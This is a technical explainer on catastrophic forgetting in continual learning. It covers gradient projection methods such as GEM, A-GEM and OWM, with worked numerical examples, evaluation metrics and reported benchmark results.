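# Orthogonal gradient projection for continual learning: GEM, OWM, GPM and their use in prompt tuning and model editing

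## Why do neural networks forget, and how can the direction of an update prevent it?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. When a neural network that has learned one task is trained on another, its performance on the first usually drops sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To reduce this forgetting, gradient projection methods remove the part of each update that points along directions the earlier tasks depend on, and apply only the rest.

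In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums involving the number one, then on 17 involving the number two. After one round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. They called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget too, but far less. Three years earlier, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts this history.

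Newer architectures also forget. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer (the design behind current language models) with two million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1000, one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed completely.

### Two weights, two tasks

A model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is enough to show the cause of forgetting. Task A has a single example, the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2, and training has produced the weights (1, 1), which give 2. Task B also has one example, the input (1, 0) with the correct answer 3. The current weights give 1, which is 2 too low.

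With the loss ½(output − answer)², the gradient is the error times the input, here −2 × (1, 0) = (−2, 0). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a step of size 1 moves the weights to (3, 1). The output for task B is now correct, but the output for task A is now 4. The loss for B contains no term for A, so nothing opposed changing a weight that both tasks use. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) give the same explanation for deep networks, which is that training on B changes weights that matter for A.

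Yet the weights (3, −1) solve both tasks. Reaching them from (1, 1) means moving along (1, −1), which is orthogonal to A's input, so a move of any length in this direction leaves A's output at 2. Projection finds this direction by removing the part of B's gradient, (−2, 0), that lies along A's input, (1, 1). That part is (−1, −1), and subtracting it leaves (−1, 1). A gradient descent step of size 1 then moves the weights to (2, 0), which keeps A's output at 2 and raises B's from 1 to 2. Each further step of this size halves B's remaining error.

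Learning B with the projected gradient is slower, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two inputs. If B's input had been (1, −1), the plain gradient would not have harmed A. If it had been (2, 2), which points the same way as A's input, projection would have removed the whole gradient and the network could not have learned B.

For linear models like this one, Evron, Moroshko and Ward (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, connect forgetting to alternating projections, a method that looks for a point common to several sets by moving to the nearest point of each in turn. Plain training on B made one such move, to the nearest weights that solve B. If training kept alternating between A and B, A's error after each visit to B would be 2, then 1, then ½. They prove that when training cycles through T tasks in d dimensions for k iterations,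 forgetting is at most T² times the smaller of 1/√k and d/k. Revisiting tasks therefore reduces forgetting, but in continual learning the old data are usually gone after one visit.

Networks usually forget an old task even though they have enough capacity for both the old and the new one. The review by van de Ven and colleagues points out that the same network can typically learn both tasks if training mixes their examples. Capacity does eventually become a limit. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on text that the models had generated themselves. The model that had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. The one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to its capacity, and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

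Keeping what a model has learned (stability) often reduces its ability to learn something new (plasticity), and vice versa. This is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Marek and colleagues dispute that the two are inherently opposed, arguing that the conflict depends on spare capacity and on whether the training objective carries any information about the old data. The two-weight model fits that view as long as the inputs differ in direction. Inputs that share a direction, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), do conflict unless the same weights can produce both answers.

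### Settings, benchmarks and scores

Continual learning looks much harder on some tests than on others. Suppose a network first learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses. In a task-incremental test, the network receives each picture along with the two animals to choose between, such as cat and dog. In a class-incremental test, it must choose among all four animals.

In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran the same methods in task-incremental and class-incremental tests on 100 classes of images. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, scored 76.34% in the task-incremental test and 8.24% in the class-incremental one. Plain sequential training scored 61.43% and 7.71%, and training on everything at once scored 78.78% and 49.78%. EWC was therefore close to training on everything at once in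 the first test, but barely better than plain sequential training in the second. The likely reason is that a network can still distinguish cats from dogs and cows from horses perfectly without ever having compared a cat with a cow. Projection also preserves old answers without adding that comparison, so it may have the same problem. A good task-incremental score is also less impressive than it sounds, because giving each task its own small sub-network scored 76.83% in this experiment, slightly more than EWC.

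Three image benchmarks recur in the projection literature:

- Permuted MNIST takes a standard set of handwritten digits and shuffles the pixels by a different fixed random rule for each task. The ten possible answers stay the same, so the model can do without being told the task.
- Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into separate tasks, most often ten tasks of ten classes.
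- Split miniImageNet does the same with 100 classes of more detailed photographs, usually as 20 tasks of five.

Permuted MNIST has since fallen out of favour as too artificial, so results on it alone deserve some caution.

The usual scores come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, the paper that introduced the projection method GEM. Write R(i, j) for the test accuracy on task j after the model has finished training on task i. With T tasks, average accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT) are:

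ACC = [R(T, 1) + R(T, 2) + … + R(T, T)] / T

BWT = [(R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1)

Take some invented accuracies for three tasks:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | – |
| Task 3 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

ACC is the mean of the bottom row, (0.72 + 0.84 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.82. BWT is the mean change in accuracy on the earlier tasks since the model learned each one. The changes are 0.72 − 0.96 = −0.24 and 0.84 − 0.90 = −0.06, so BWT is −0.15, an average loss of 15 percentage points. A positive BWT would mean that later training had improved accuracy on the earlier tasks.

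Neither ACC nor BWT is much use alone. A model that forgets its first task and scores 0% on it, but 100% on its second, has the same ACC as one that scores 100% on the first and, having learned nothing new, 0% on the second. BWT doesn't penalize a failure to learn, since a model that stops learning after its first task also stops forgetting.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network with no protection against forgetting on a series of tasks, each using digits rotated by a different angle. One pass through each task's data gave an ACC of 0.53 and a BWT of −0.08. With five passes, both scores fell, to 0.43 and −0.40, so more training on each task made the final model worse.

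Both scores also leave out what happens during a task. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on all the data seen so far each time a new task arrived, which should be the ideal protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task still fell steeply at each switch before recovering, a temporary drop they call the stability gap.

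### The arithmetic of projection

With more than one direction to protect, the calculation needs a matrix. Let the columns of M be the protected directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another (orthonormal, in the usual term). For a gradient g, the product Mᵀg measures how far g extends along each protected direction, and MMᵀg rebuilds that part of g as a vector. The allowed part is the remainder:

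g′ = g − MMᵀg

In three dimensions, let the protected directions be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and let g = (2, 5, 0). The extent of g is 2 along the first direction and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 along the second. The protected part is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4), which leaves g′ = (0, 3.2, −2.4) as the allowed part. Multiplying g′ by either protected direction entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, so g′ is perpendicular to both.

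A small enough step against g′ still lowers the new task's loss. The decrease is proportional to the dot product of g and g′, which equals the squared length of g′ (here 16). The new task stops improving only when g′ is zero, either because g happens to lie entirely inside the protected subspace or because that subspace now covers every direction. In the example, two of the three directions are protected, so protecting a third would leave none free.

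In a real network, each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021), which introduced the method GPM, starts from the fact that the gradient for one example is an error vector times xᵀ. Each row of the gradient matrix G is therefore a multiple of the input, as in the two-weight model. Projecting every row gives G − GMMᵀ. If the columns of M span all the old inputs, then MMᵀx = x for any old input x, and the projected update multiplied by x gives Gx − Gx = 0. The update therefore leaves the layer's output on old examples unchanged. The next layer then receives the same inputs as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer, so the network's final output on old examples does not change either.

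In this literature, the null space of a set of inputs is the set of weight changes that leave a layer's output unchanged on those inputs. In the three-dimensional example, if the two protected directions are the old inputs, the null space is the line through the origin and (0, 0.8, −0.6).

Exact null spaces are rare in practice because thousands of activation vectors from real images nearly always extend at least slightly in every direction. No nonzero change is then perfectly safe. The usual remedy is singular value decomposition (SVD), a factorisation that ranks directions by how much of the data lies along them. If the old inputs are the columns of a matrix A, SVD factors it as A = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are orthonormal directions and Σ contains a singular value for each. The square of a singular value is the energy of the inputs along that direction, which is the sum of their squared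 components.

Suppose the singular values are 10, 3 and 1. Their energies are 100, 9 and 1, which total 110. The top direction holds about 91% of the energy, and the top two hold about 99%. A method with a threshold of 0.95 would protect the top two and treat the third as an approximate null space, where an update changes the old outputs slightly. A threshold of 0.995 would protect all three, and the layer could learn nothing more.

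### Projection and the other remedies

The main alternatives work differently:

- EWC adds to the new task's loss a penalty of (λ/2)Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)² for each weight θᵢ, where θᵢᴬ is its value after task A, Fᵢ estimates its importance for A, and λ sets the overall strength.
- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the new training data.
- Network growth adds fresh units for each task and often freezes the old ones, so that the model gets larger as tasks accumulate.

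The two-weight model shows how penalizing changes to single weights differs from restricting the direction of an update. Both weights matter equally for A, so EWC penalizes changes to both equally. With λ = 1 it settles at (2, 1), where A's answer is 3 and B's is 2, each wrong by 1. Because EWC estimates each weight's importance separately, it cannot represent the fact that raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves A's answer unchanged. A fuller matrix of importances could represent this, but it would need more memory and computation.

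More generally, Hess and colleagues describe replay and penalties as changing the loss that training minimises, and projection as changing only the path training takes. The two approaches can in principle be combined, but in their experiments adding gradient projection to replay brought no clear and consistent benefit. They also note that strictly orthogonal methods struggle when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily, as in the (1, 1) and (2, 2) case. Replay has the stronger general record. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, it was the only strategy among the top performers in every setting. However, it needs old examples or a way to generate them, which many projection methods do not.

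Projection methods differ mainly in what they put in M. GEM uses the gradients of the old tasks' losses, and corrects a new gradient only when it conflicts with them. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) uses the gradients of the network's outputs. Orthogonal weights modification (OWM) and GPM use the inputs to each layer, while some methods for editing language models use vectors that represent stored facts. The choice affects the size of each vector in M. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a gradient has a million entries, while an input has a thousand.

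## How does GEM use stored examples to correct a gradient?

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), stores some examples from every old task. If an update would raise the loss on any old task's stored examples, GEM replaces it with the nearest update that would not.

The memory has a fixed size, which the tasks share equally, and each task's share holds the last examples from its training data. The simplest use for them would be replay, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected a network that trained repeatedly on so few examples to overfit them. They also decided against holding the network's old predictions fixed, because an old task could then never improve. GEM sets a ceiling instead. Write ℓₖ(θ) for the average loss on task k's stored examples when the network has weights θ, and θₜ₋₁ for the weights at the end of task t − 1. While the network learns task t, the requirement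 is:

ℓₖ(θ) ≤ ℓₖ(θₜ₋₁) for every k < t

### From losses to angles

GEM enforces the ceiling at each step. If no step raises an old loss, that loss cannot end up above its starting value. This rule is slightly stricter than the ceiling, which would allow a loss that has fallen to rise back to its starting value.

For a small enough step, the loss is close to linear in the weights. Let gₖ be the gradient of ℓₖ, and let g′ be the vector that gradient descent subtracts, scaled by a step size α. The step then changes ℓₖ by about −α times the dot product g′·gₖ, so the old loss does not rise as long as:

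g′·gₖ ≥ 0 for every k < t

Geometrically, the update may make an angle of at most 90° with each old gradient.

The linear approximation is least reliable just after a task switch, when the old losses are near their minimum and their gradients are near zero. In the two-weight model with weights (1, 1), task A (input (1, 1), answer 2) has zero loss and a zero gradient, so the constraint permits any step. A step of size 0.1 against task B's gradient, (−2, 0), moves the weights to (1.2, 1) and A's output to 2.2. A now has a nonzero gradient, (0.2, 0.2), so GEM moves the weights along (1, −1) from here, which keeps A's output at 2.2. With a step of size 1, which solves B immediately but increases A's error, GEM would never correct the gradient. Projection based on A's input protects A from the first step, because the input stays nonzero when the loss is zero.

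Hess and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which GEM had considerably larger stability gaps than replay, which fits this picture.

### The nearest allowed update

When the new task's gradient g satisfies every constraint, GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the closest vector that does:

minimise ½‖g − g′‖² subject to g′·gₖ ≥ 0 for every k < t

Suppose a network with two weights has learned tasks 1 and 2 and is now learning task 3. The new gradient is g = (3, −1), and the old gradients are g₁ = (0, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The dot products of g with the old gradients are −1 and −4, so an uncorrected step would increase the loss on both old tasks. The corrected update (a, b) must satisfy b ≥ 0 for task 1 and b ≥ a for task 2. The nearest point to (3, −1) that meets both conditions is (1, 1). Its dot products with g₁, g₂ and g are 1, 0 and 2, so a small step lowers the losses on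 tasks 1 and 3 and leaves the loss on task 2 unchanged.

An update orthogonal to both old gradients would need b = 0 and b = a. Only (0, 0) satisfies both conditions, so the network would learn nothing.

For each old task, GEM's inequality rules out only the half of update directions that would harm that task. An equality also rules out the directions that would help it, and each independent protected vector removes one dimension from the updates available to the new task. If updates must be orthogonal to the old tasks' gradients, those tasks can neither worsen nor improve, to first order, whereas GEM allows positive backward transfer. The inequalities are not always looser in practice, though. If two old tasks have exactly opposite gradients, an update that harms neither must be orthogonal to both gradients.

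GEM allows updates that help old tasks and blocks only those that harm them. To tell the two apart, it needs the current sign of each old gradient, so it must recompute these gradients from stored data at every step. A method that blocks movement in both directions along a gradient, such as orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), can record the direction once and discard the data.

### The quadratic program and its correction

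GEM minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, which is a quadratic program. The program has one unknown for every weight in the network, or 1,109,240 in the largest network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained. They therefore solved the dual problem, which has one unknown per old task.

To derive it, let the rows of a matrix G be the old gradients, and attach a multiplier vₖ ≥ 0 to each constraint. The Lagrangian is:

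L(g′, v) = ½‖g − g′‖² − vᵀGg′

Setting its derivative with respect to g′ to zero gives g′ = g + Gᵀv. The corrected update is therefore the new gradient plus some non-negative amount of each old one. Substituting this back leaves a problem in v alone:

minimise ½vᵀGGᵀv + gᵀGᵀv subject to v ≥ 0

In the example, GEM minimises ½v₁² + v₁v₂ + v₂² − v₁ − 4v₂. Without the condition v ≥ 0, the minimum would be at v = (−2, 3), which gives g′ = (0, 0), the strictly orthogonal answer. With the condition, the minimum is at v = (0, 2), which gives g′ = (3, −1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (1, 1), as before.

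The conference version of the GEM paper gave these formulas but defined G as the negative of the old gradients. Taken literally, this definition reverses every constraint and permits only updates that harm old tasks or have no effect on them. In the example, GEM would leave the harmful gradient (3, −1) unchanged. Zhou and Li (2021) rederived the dual in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*. They kept the minus sign in G, changed the linear term to −gᵀGᵀv, and recovered the update as g − Gᵀv, which is equivalent to the version above. According to Hess and colleagues, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato corrected their online preprint in September 2022 by dropping the minus sign.

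Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) repeated the error in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, as did Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) in *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*. The original mistake was probably only in the write-up, since reversed constraints could hardly have produced the improvements on old tasks that the 2017 experiments found.

### The 20-task experiments

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on sequences of 20 tasks, with small networks and usually a single pass through the data. Each CIFAR-100 task had five classes and 2,500 training examples. The network had a separate output layer for each task and received the task's identity, so the test was task-incremental.

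Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose steadily with the number of stored examples. The comparison is with iCaRL, which also stores examples and classifies a new image by comparing it with those of each class:

| Stored examples | GEM | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.487 | 0.436 |
| 1,280 | 0.579 | 0.494 |
| 2,560 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| 5,120 | 0.654 | 0.508 |

A memory of 200 images holds two per class. A memory of 5,120 holds 256 per task, about a tenth of the training data, and at that size adding more memory was helping less. GEM's margin over iCaRL is hard to interpret. A conference reviewer of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's paper pointed out that iCaRL learns to choose among all 100 classes while GEM chooses among only five, and asked whether iCaRL's choices had been restricted in the same way.

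In the experiment with rotated digits, each task had 1,000 training examples. The table gives average accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT) after one, two or five passes through them:

| Method | ACC, 1 pass | ACC, 2 passes | ACC, 5 passes | BWT, 1 pass | BWT, 2 passes | BWT, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| EWC | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
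| Separate input layer per task | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Separate small network per task | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No protection | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| All tasks shuffled together | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After one pass through the data, accuracy on old tasks was on average five points higher than when the network first learned them, a gain that strict orthogonality is designed to rule out. GEM also outperformed a network trained on all the tasks shuffled together, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treated as an upper bound. A likely reason is that this network was trained on each example only once, while GEM reused its 5,120 stored examples, about a quarter of all the training data, at every step.

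Using the stored examples adds a backward pass for every old task to each training step, which means 19 extra passes per step during the last of 20 tasks. The added time was tolerable on the digit tasks, where training on a CPU took GEM 77 seconds for permuted digits and 135 for rotated ones, compared with 11 for a plain network and 179 and 169 for EWC. On a larger network, GEM was much slower than EWC. When Chaudhry and colleagues trained on a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks on a GPU, plain training took 105 seconds, EWC 250 and GEM 5,238. GEM also has to hold one full gradient per old task in memory while it trains.

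### A-GEM: one constraint for all old tasks

Chaudhry and colleagues proposed averaged GEM (A-GEM) to cut this cost. It draws a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks together and computes a single reference gradient, g_ref. The only constraint is g′·g_ref ≥ 0. If g already satisfies it, A-GEM leaves g alone. Otherwise the quadratic program has one multiplier and an exact solution:

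g′ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) g_ref

In the example, the average old gradient is (−0.5, 1). Its dot product with g is −2.5 and its squared length is 1.25, so g′ = (3, −1) + 2 × (−0.5, 1) = (2, 1). The table compares g′ with the other updates. Each entry is the dot product of an update with a task's gradient, so a positive number means a small step lowers that task's loss.

| Update | Task 1 | Task 2 | New task |
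|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, (3, −1) | −1 | −4 | 10 |
| GEM, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A-GEM, (2, 1) | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Strict orthogonality, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A-GEM makes more progress on the new task than GEM, but it still harms task 2. The gain on task 1 offsets this harm, so the average does not change. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) also objects that a constraint on the average can permit steps that harm a single task.

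In experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, replacing GEM's separate constraint for each old task with A-GEM's single averaged constraint made little difference to overall accuracy. They made 20 tasks from each dataset, used three to choose settings such as the learning rate, and reported results on the other 17. On CIFAR-100, A-GEM scored 62.3% and GEM 61.2%, compared with 42.9% for plain training and 68.3% for training on all the tasks together. On permuted digits, GEM scored 89.5% and A-GEM 89.1%. Enforcing the constraint of one randomly chosen old task at each step scored only 56.2% on CIFAR-100, so averaging over the tasks seems to matter.

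A-GEM trained much faster than GEM, though perhaps not by the factor of about 100 that Chaudhry and colleagues reported. The training times in their appendix imply a factor of 7 on permuted digits and 12 on CIFAR-100. A-GEM was faster partly because it needed fewer corrections. As tasks accumulated, GEM's gradient violated at least one constraint at almost every step, whereas A-GEM's rate of violations levelled off much lower.

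### Are a few stored examples enough?

GEM limits the loss on the stored examples, but the loss on the rest of an old task's data may still rise. Chaudhry and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell on the worst-affected old CIFAR-100 task. With GEM, it fell 5 points on stored examples and 14 on test examples. With A-GEM, it fell 15 points on both. GEM's stronger guarantee for individual tasks held on the stored examples, but almost none of the benefit carried over to new images.

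Liu and colleagues analyse this as a problem of generalisation. The dot product of g′ with the true old gradient could be lower than its dot product with the gradient on the stored examples by an amount Δ. One part of their bound on Δ depends on how large and varied the set of allowed updates is, and the other shrinks with the square root of the number of stored examples. An update that only just satisfies GEM's constraint, with a dot product of zero, has no margin to absorb this error. GEM also imposes only one inequality per task, which leaves a network with a million weights a great deal of freedom to drift.

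The usual remedy is a setting called memory strength, γ. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato briefly describe it as a small constant added to the solution v that favoured improvement on old tasks. They set it to 0.5 in their main experiments. Liu and colleagues argue that it works by imposing a positive margin, and found that it raised average accuracy by 1.85 points on permuted digits and 1.55 on rotated ones.

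They also tightened the constraints by using a separate one for each layer or for each half of a task's memory. Splitting the constraints this way prevents a benefit in one part of the network from offsetting harm in another. In the worked example, the update (1, 1) is neutral for task 2 only because the contributions of the two weights, −1 and 1, cancel. On CIFAR-100, using both kinds of split raised accuracy from 73.6% to 75.5% and backward transfer from −1.4 points to +0.3. The room for improvement was modest, since a network with no protection scored 68.7% in this set-up. Too much splitting can make results worse, as happened when each memory was divided into three instead of two. In the worked example, a separate constraint on each weight would cut the update from (3, −1) to zero.

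Memory strength, γ, has a more specific effect in the published code than its description suggests. Hess and colleagues found that the code requires every multiplier to be at least γ, rather than adding γ to the solution, and does so only when g violates some constraint. Because v can then be written as γ plus a non-negative remainder, this is equivalent to adding γ times every old gradient to g and then projecting the sum in the ordinary way. In the example with γ = 0.5, g becomes (2.5, 0) and the projection gives (1.25, 1.25). Task 1 gains more than before, but task 2's margin is still zero, so memory strength does not guarantee a positive margin for every task.

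Adding old gradients to the new one is a form of replay, and its weight grows with the number of tasks. During the twentieth task, with γ at 0.5, any correction gives the old gradients together at least 9.5 times the weight of the new one. GEM's good results in 2017 may therefore be partly due to replay as well as projection.

The best value of γ varies a lot between datasets. When Hess and colleagues added GEM's correction to ordinary replay with γ at 0.5, accuracy on rotated digits rose from 91.9% to 93.7%. Accuracy fell from 48.6% to 23.9% on a CIFAR-100 test in which each task brought new members of the same 20 broad categories, and this drop disappeared only when γ was below 0.05. The default in a continual-learning code library is still 0.5, according to the documentation page AImageLab's *GEM*.

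Hess and colleagues also report that plain replay consistently reaches higher final accuracy than GEM or A-GEM. They suspect that GEM makes poor use of its memory because it uses stored examples only to limit updates instead of training on them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoided replay because they feared overfitting, which has turned out to be a less serious problem than they expected.

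## How does OWM protect old tasks without storing their data?

GEM stores old examples because the gradients of the old losses change whenever the weights do. *Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduces orthogonal weights modification (OWM), which protects the inputs each layer received during old tasks, because old images don't change. OWM summarises these inputs in one matrix per layer and discards the data.

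### From gradients to inputs

The chain rule shows why a layer's gradient is an error vector times its input. If the layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, its i-th output is yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss L only through yᵢ, which changes by xⱼ for each unit of change in Wᵢⱼ. With δᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to yᵢ, the gradient is:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ, or G = δxᵀ for the whole matrix

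For a batch, the gradients of the examples add up, so every row of G is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs.

OWM multiplies the gradient G by a matrix P with Pa = 0 for every old input a, so a step of any length leaves the layer's output on a unchanged, whereas GEM's constraint is reliable only for short steps.

Like strict orthogonality to old gradients, OWM prevents old tasks from improving. If the old examples came back, P would reduce their gradients to zero, so the network could not relearn them. *Orthogonal Weight Modification Enhances Learning Scalability and Convergence Efficiency without Gradient Backpropagation* (2026) tries to make relearning possible by building P from the inputs of every category except the one in training. OWM also works poorly with replay, because a projector that captures the replayed examples well removes almost all of their gradient, as *Layerwise Proximal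 Replay* (2024) shows.

### From one layer to the whole network

Activation functions have no weights to change, so preserving one layer's output also preserves the next layer's input, and so on up to the network's final output. This induction from layer to layer needs several conditions:

- P must cancel every old input exactly. *IF2Net* (2023) notes how difficult it is to find a matrix that always does.
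- Every other trainable part needs protection too. A freely trained bias, for instance, shifts a layer's output on old and new examples alike. One solution is to add an entry fixed at 1 to the input, which turns the bias into an ordinary weight.
- The optimiser must not reintroduce what P removed. Momentum left over from earlier training can still point into the protected subspace, as *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026) points out.

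When a condition fails slightly, the error can grow with depth, because a small shift in one layer's output gives the next layer an input that its projector may not cover. Recurrent networks may be especially prone to this because they feed a layer's output back into it. In *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning*, Duncker, Driscoll and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on two tasks in turn. Projecting only on the input side, as OWM does, caused more forgetting than projecting on both the input and output sides.

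### The projector and the role of α

With the old inputs as the columns of a matrix A, OWM's projector is:

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive constant. The paper's main text omits the final transpose, without which the matrix sizes do not generally match. The methods section of an earlier version, *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (2018), includes it.

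The earlier version explains α as a safeguard for the matrix inverse. If a layer has seen more inputs than it has dimensions, as is normal, AᵀA has no inverse, but AᵀA + αI always does. α also makes the projection soft. The formula is equivalent to P = α(AAᵀ + αI)⁻¹, so along a direction in which the old inputs have energy s, P lets through a fraction α/(s + α) of the gradient. For directions with energies of 100, 9 and 1, this is about 1%, 10% and 50% when α is 1, and about 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% when α is 0.01. Duncker and colleagues interpret this kind of projection as a lower learning rate along the directions that earlier tasks used most.

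*Layerwise Proximal Replay* derives the same step from a penalty. Each OWM step in effect lowers the new loss while penalizing changes to the layer's outputs on old inputs, with a weight proportional to 1/α. Unlike EWC's penalty, this one measures change from the current outputs at each step, so it resists further drift but doesn't reverse drift that has already happened.

### Updating the projector without the old inputs

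Computing P from its definition would require all the old inputs. OWM instead starts with P = I and corrects it for one new vector x at a time:

k = Px / (α + xᵀPx)

P ← P − kxᵀP

In the two-weight model, task A's input is (1, 1). With α = 0.1, xᵀPx is 2 and k is (0.476, 0.476), so the updated P has 0.524 on its diagonal and −0.476 elsewhere. Multiplying task B's gradient, (−2, 0), by P gives (−1.05, 0.95). A step of size 1 then moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2.05, 0.05), which raises A's output from 2 to 2.10, whereas plain training would have raised it to 4. If training continues until B is solved, A's output ends at 2.18, because each projected step still has a small component along A's input.

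As long as α stays constant, this recursion gives the same P as the full formula. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, P has a million entries regardless of the number of tasks. Each training step needs one extra matrix multiplication per layer, whereas GEM needs a backward pass for every old task. P retains some information about how strongly the entries of the old inputs varied together, but it contains no individual examples.

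In practice, Zeng and colleagues update P once per batch. After finishing a task, they average the inputs in each batch, run the average through the network and use each layer's resulting input as x. This takes less computation but weakens the guarantee. For example, if a batch consists of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), their mean is (1, 0). A weight change along (0, 1) is orthogonal to the mean, but it raises the output on one input and lowers it on the other.

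Over many random batches, variation in the means reveals the other directions, but only faintly. Averaging b independent examples divides their variance by b, and there are b times fewer averages than examples, so the total squared variation around the overall mean that goes into P is b² times smaller, or 100 times smaller for batches of 10. These directions therefore get much protection only if α is small. Hidden layers add another approximation, because a network's response to an average image generally differs from its average response to the images. Batch means probably lose less information when each task contains a single class, because the examples in a batch then resemble one another.

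Zeng and colleagues also describe a faster variant that updates P after every batch while α decays during each task, and they report the same performance. With a changing α, however, the recursion no longer reproduces the formula. It weights each input by 1/α at the time of the update, so later batches get more protection than earlier ones. This may be sensible within a task, because the hidden layers are closer to their final state by the later batches, but it is harder to justify across tasks. In *Do You Remember?* (2023), which applies OWM to fake audio detection, α decays with the number of tasks, which would protect the oldest tasks least.

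### Recursive least squares and conceptors

The recursion comes from recursive least squares (RLS), a signal-processing method that fits a linear model one example at a time. RLS keeps the matrix (AAᵀ + αI)⁻¹, which is OWM's projector divided by α. With α fixed at 1, an update after every batch and a particular learning rate, OWM is essentially an older method for training neural networks with RLS. Zeng and colleagues attribute OWM's speed to this connection, since RLS converges faster than ordinary gradient descent. In their experiments, fewer than ten examples of a handwritten character were enough for satisfactory accuracy. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) connects several exact projection methods to the affine projection algorithm, which also comes from signal processing.

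OWM also had a close predecessor in continual learning. He and Jaeger (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference Using Conceptor-Aided Backpropagation*, describe the inputs to a layer with a matrix called a conceptor:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the average of xxᵀ over a task's examples, and a is a setting called the aperture. Conceptor-aided backpropagation (CAB) multiplies the new gradient by I − C, which mostly keeps the part in directions old tasks have not used. For one task with n examples, I − C equals OWM's projector with α = n/a².

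CAB and OWM differ mostly in how strongly they block updates. CAB's R is an average, so adding more examples of the same kind leaves C unchanged. With the aperture of 4 that He and Jaeger used on permuted digits, CAB lets through half of any weight update along a direction with an average squared component of 1/16, however many examples the task has. OWM sums over its inputs instead, so with a fixed α it blocks more of the update along such a direction with every batch. CAB also has two safeguards that OWM lacks. It computes R from the activations of individual examples, and it penalises the total change in the weights since the previous task.

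On ten permuted MNIST tasks, with the same small network, OWM and CAB tied at about 95.2%. OWM did better, scoring 96.3% to CAB's 94.9%, when the network learned the digits 0–4, then 5–9, and finally had to choose among all ten. This second test is harder even though it has only two tasks, which *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors* (He and Jaeger, 2017) attributes to the overlap between their inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the input spaces of the two groups of digits overlapped by about 0.95, compared with about 0.3 for the original and permuted digits. *CODE-CL* (2025) again uses conceptors for gradient projection.

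### What OWM learned

Zeng and colleagues compared OWM's accuracy with figures from other papers:

| Test | OWM | EWC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 100 tasks | about 85.4% | about 70.8% | about 82.3% (synaptic intelligence) |
| Digits 0–4, then 5–9 | 96.3% | 52.7% | 94.9% (CAB) |
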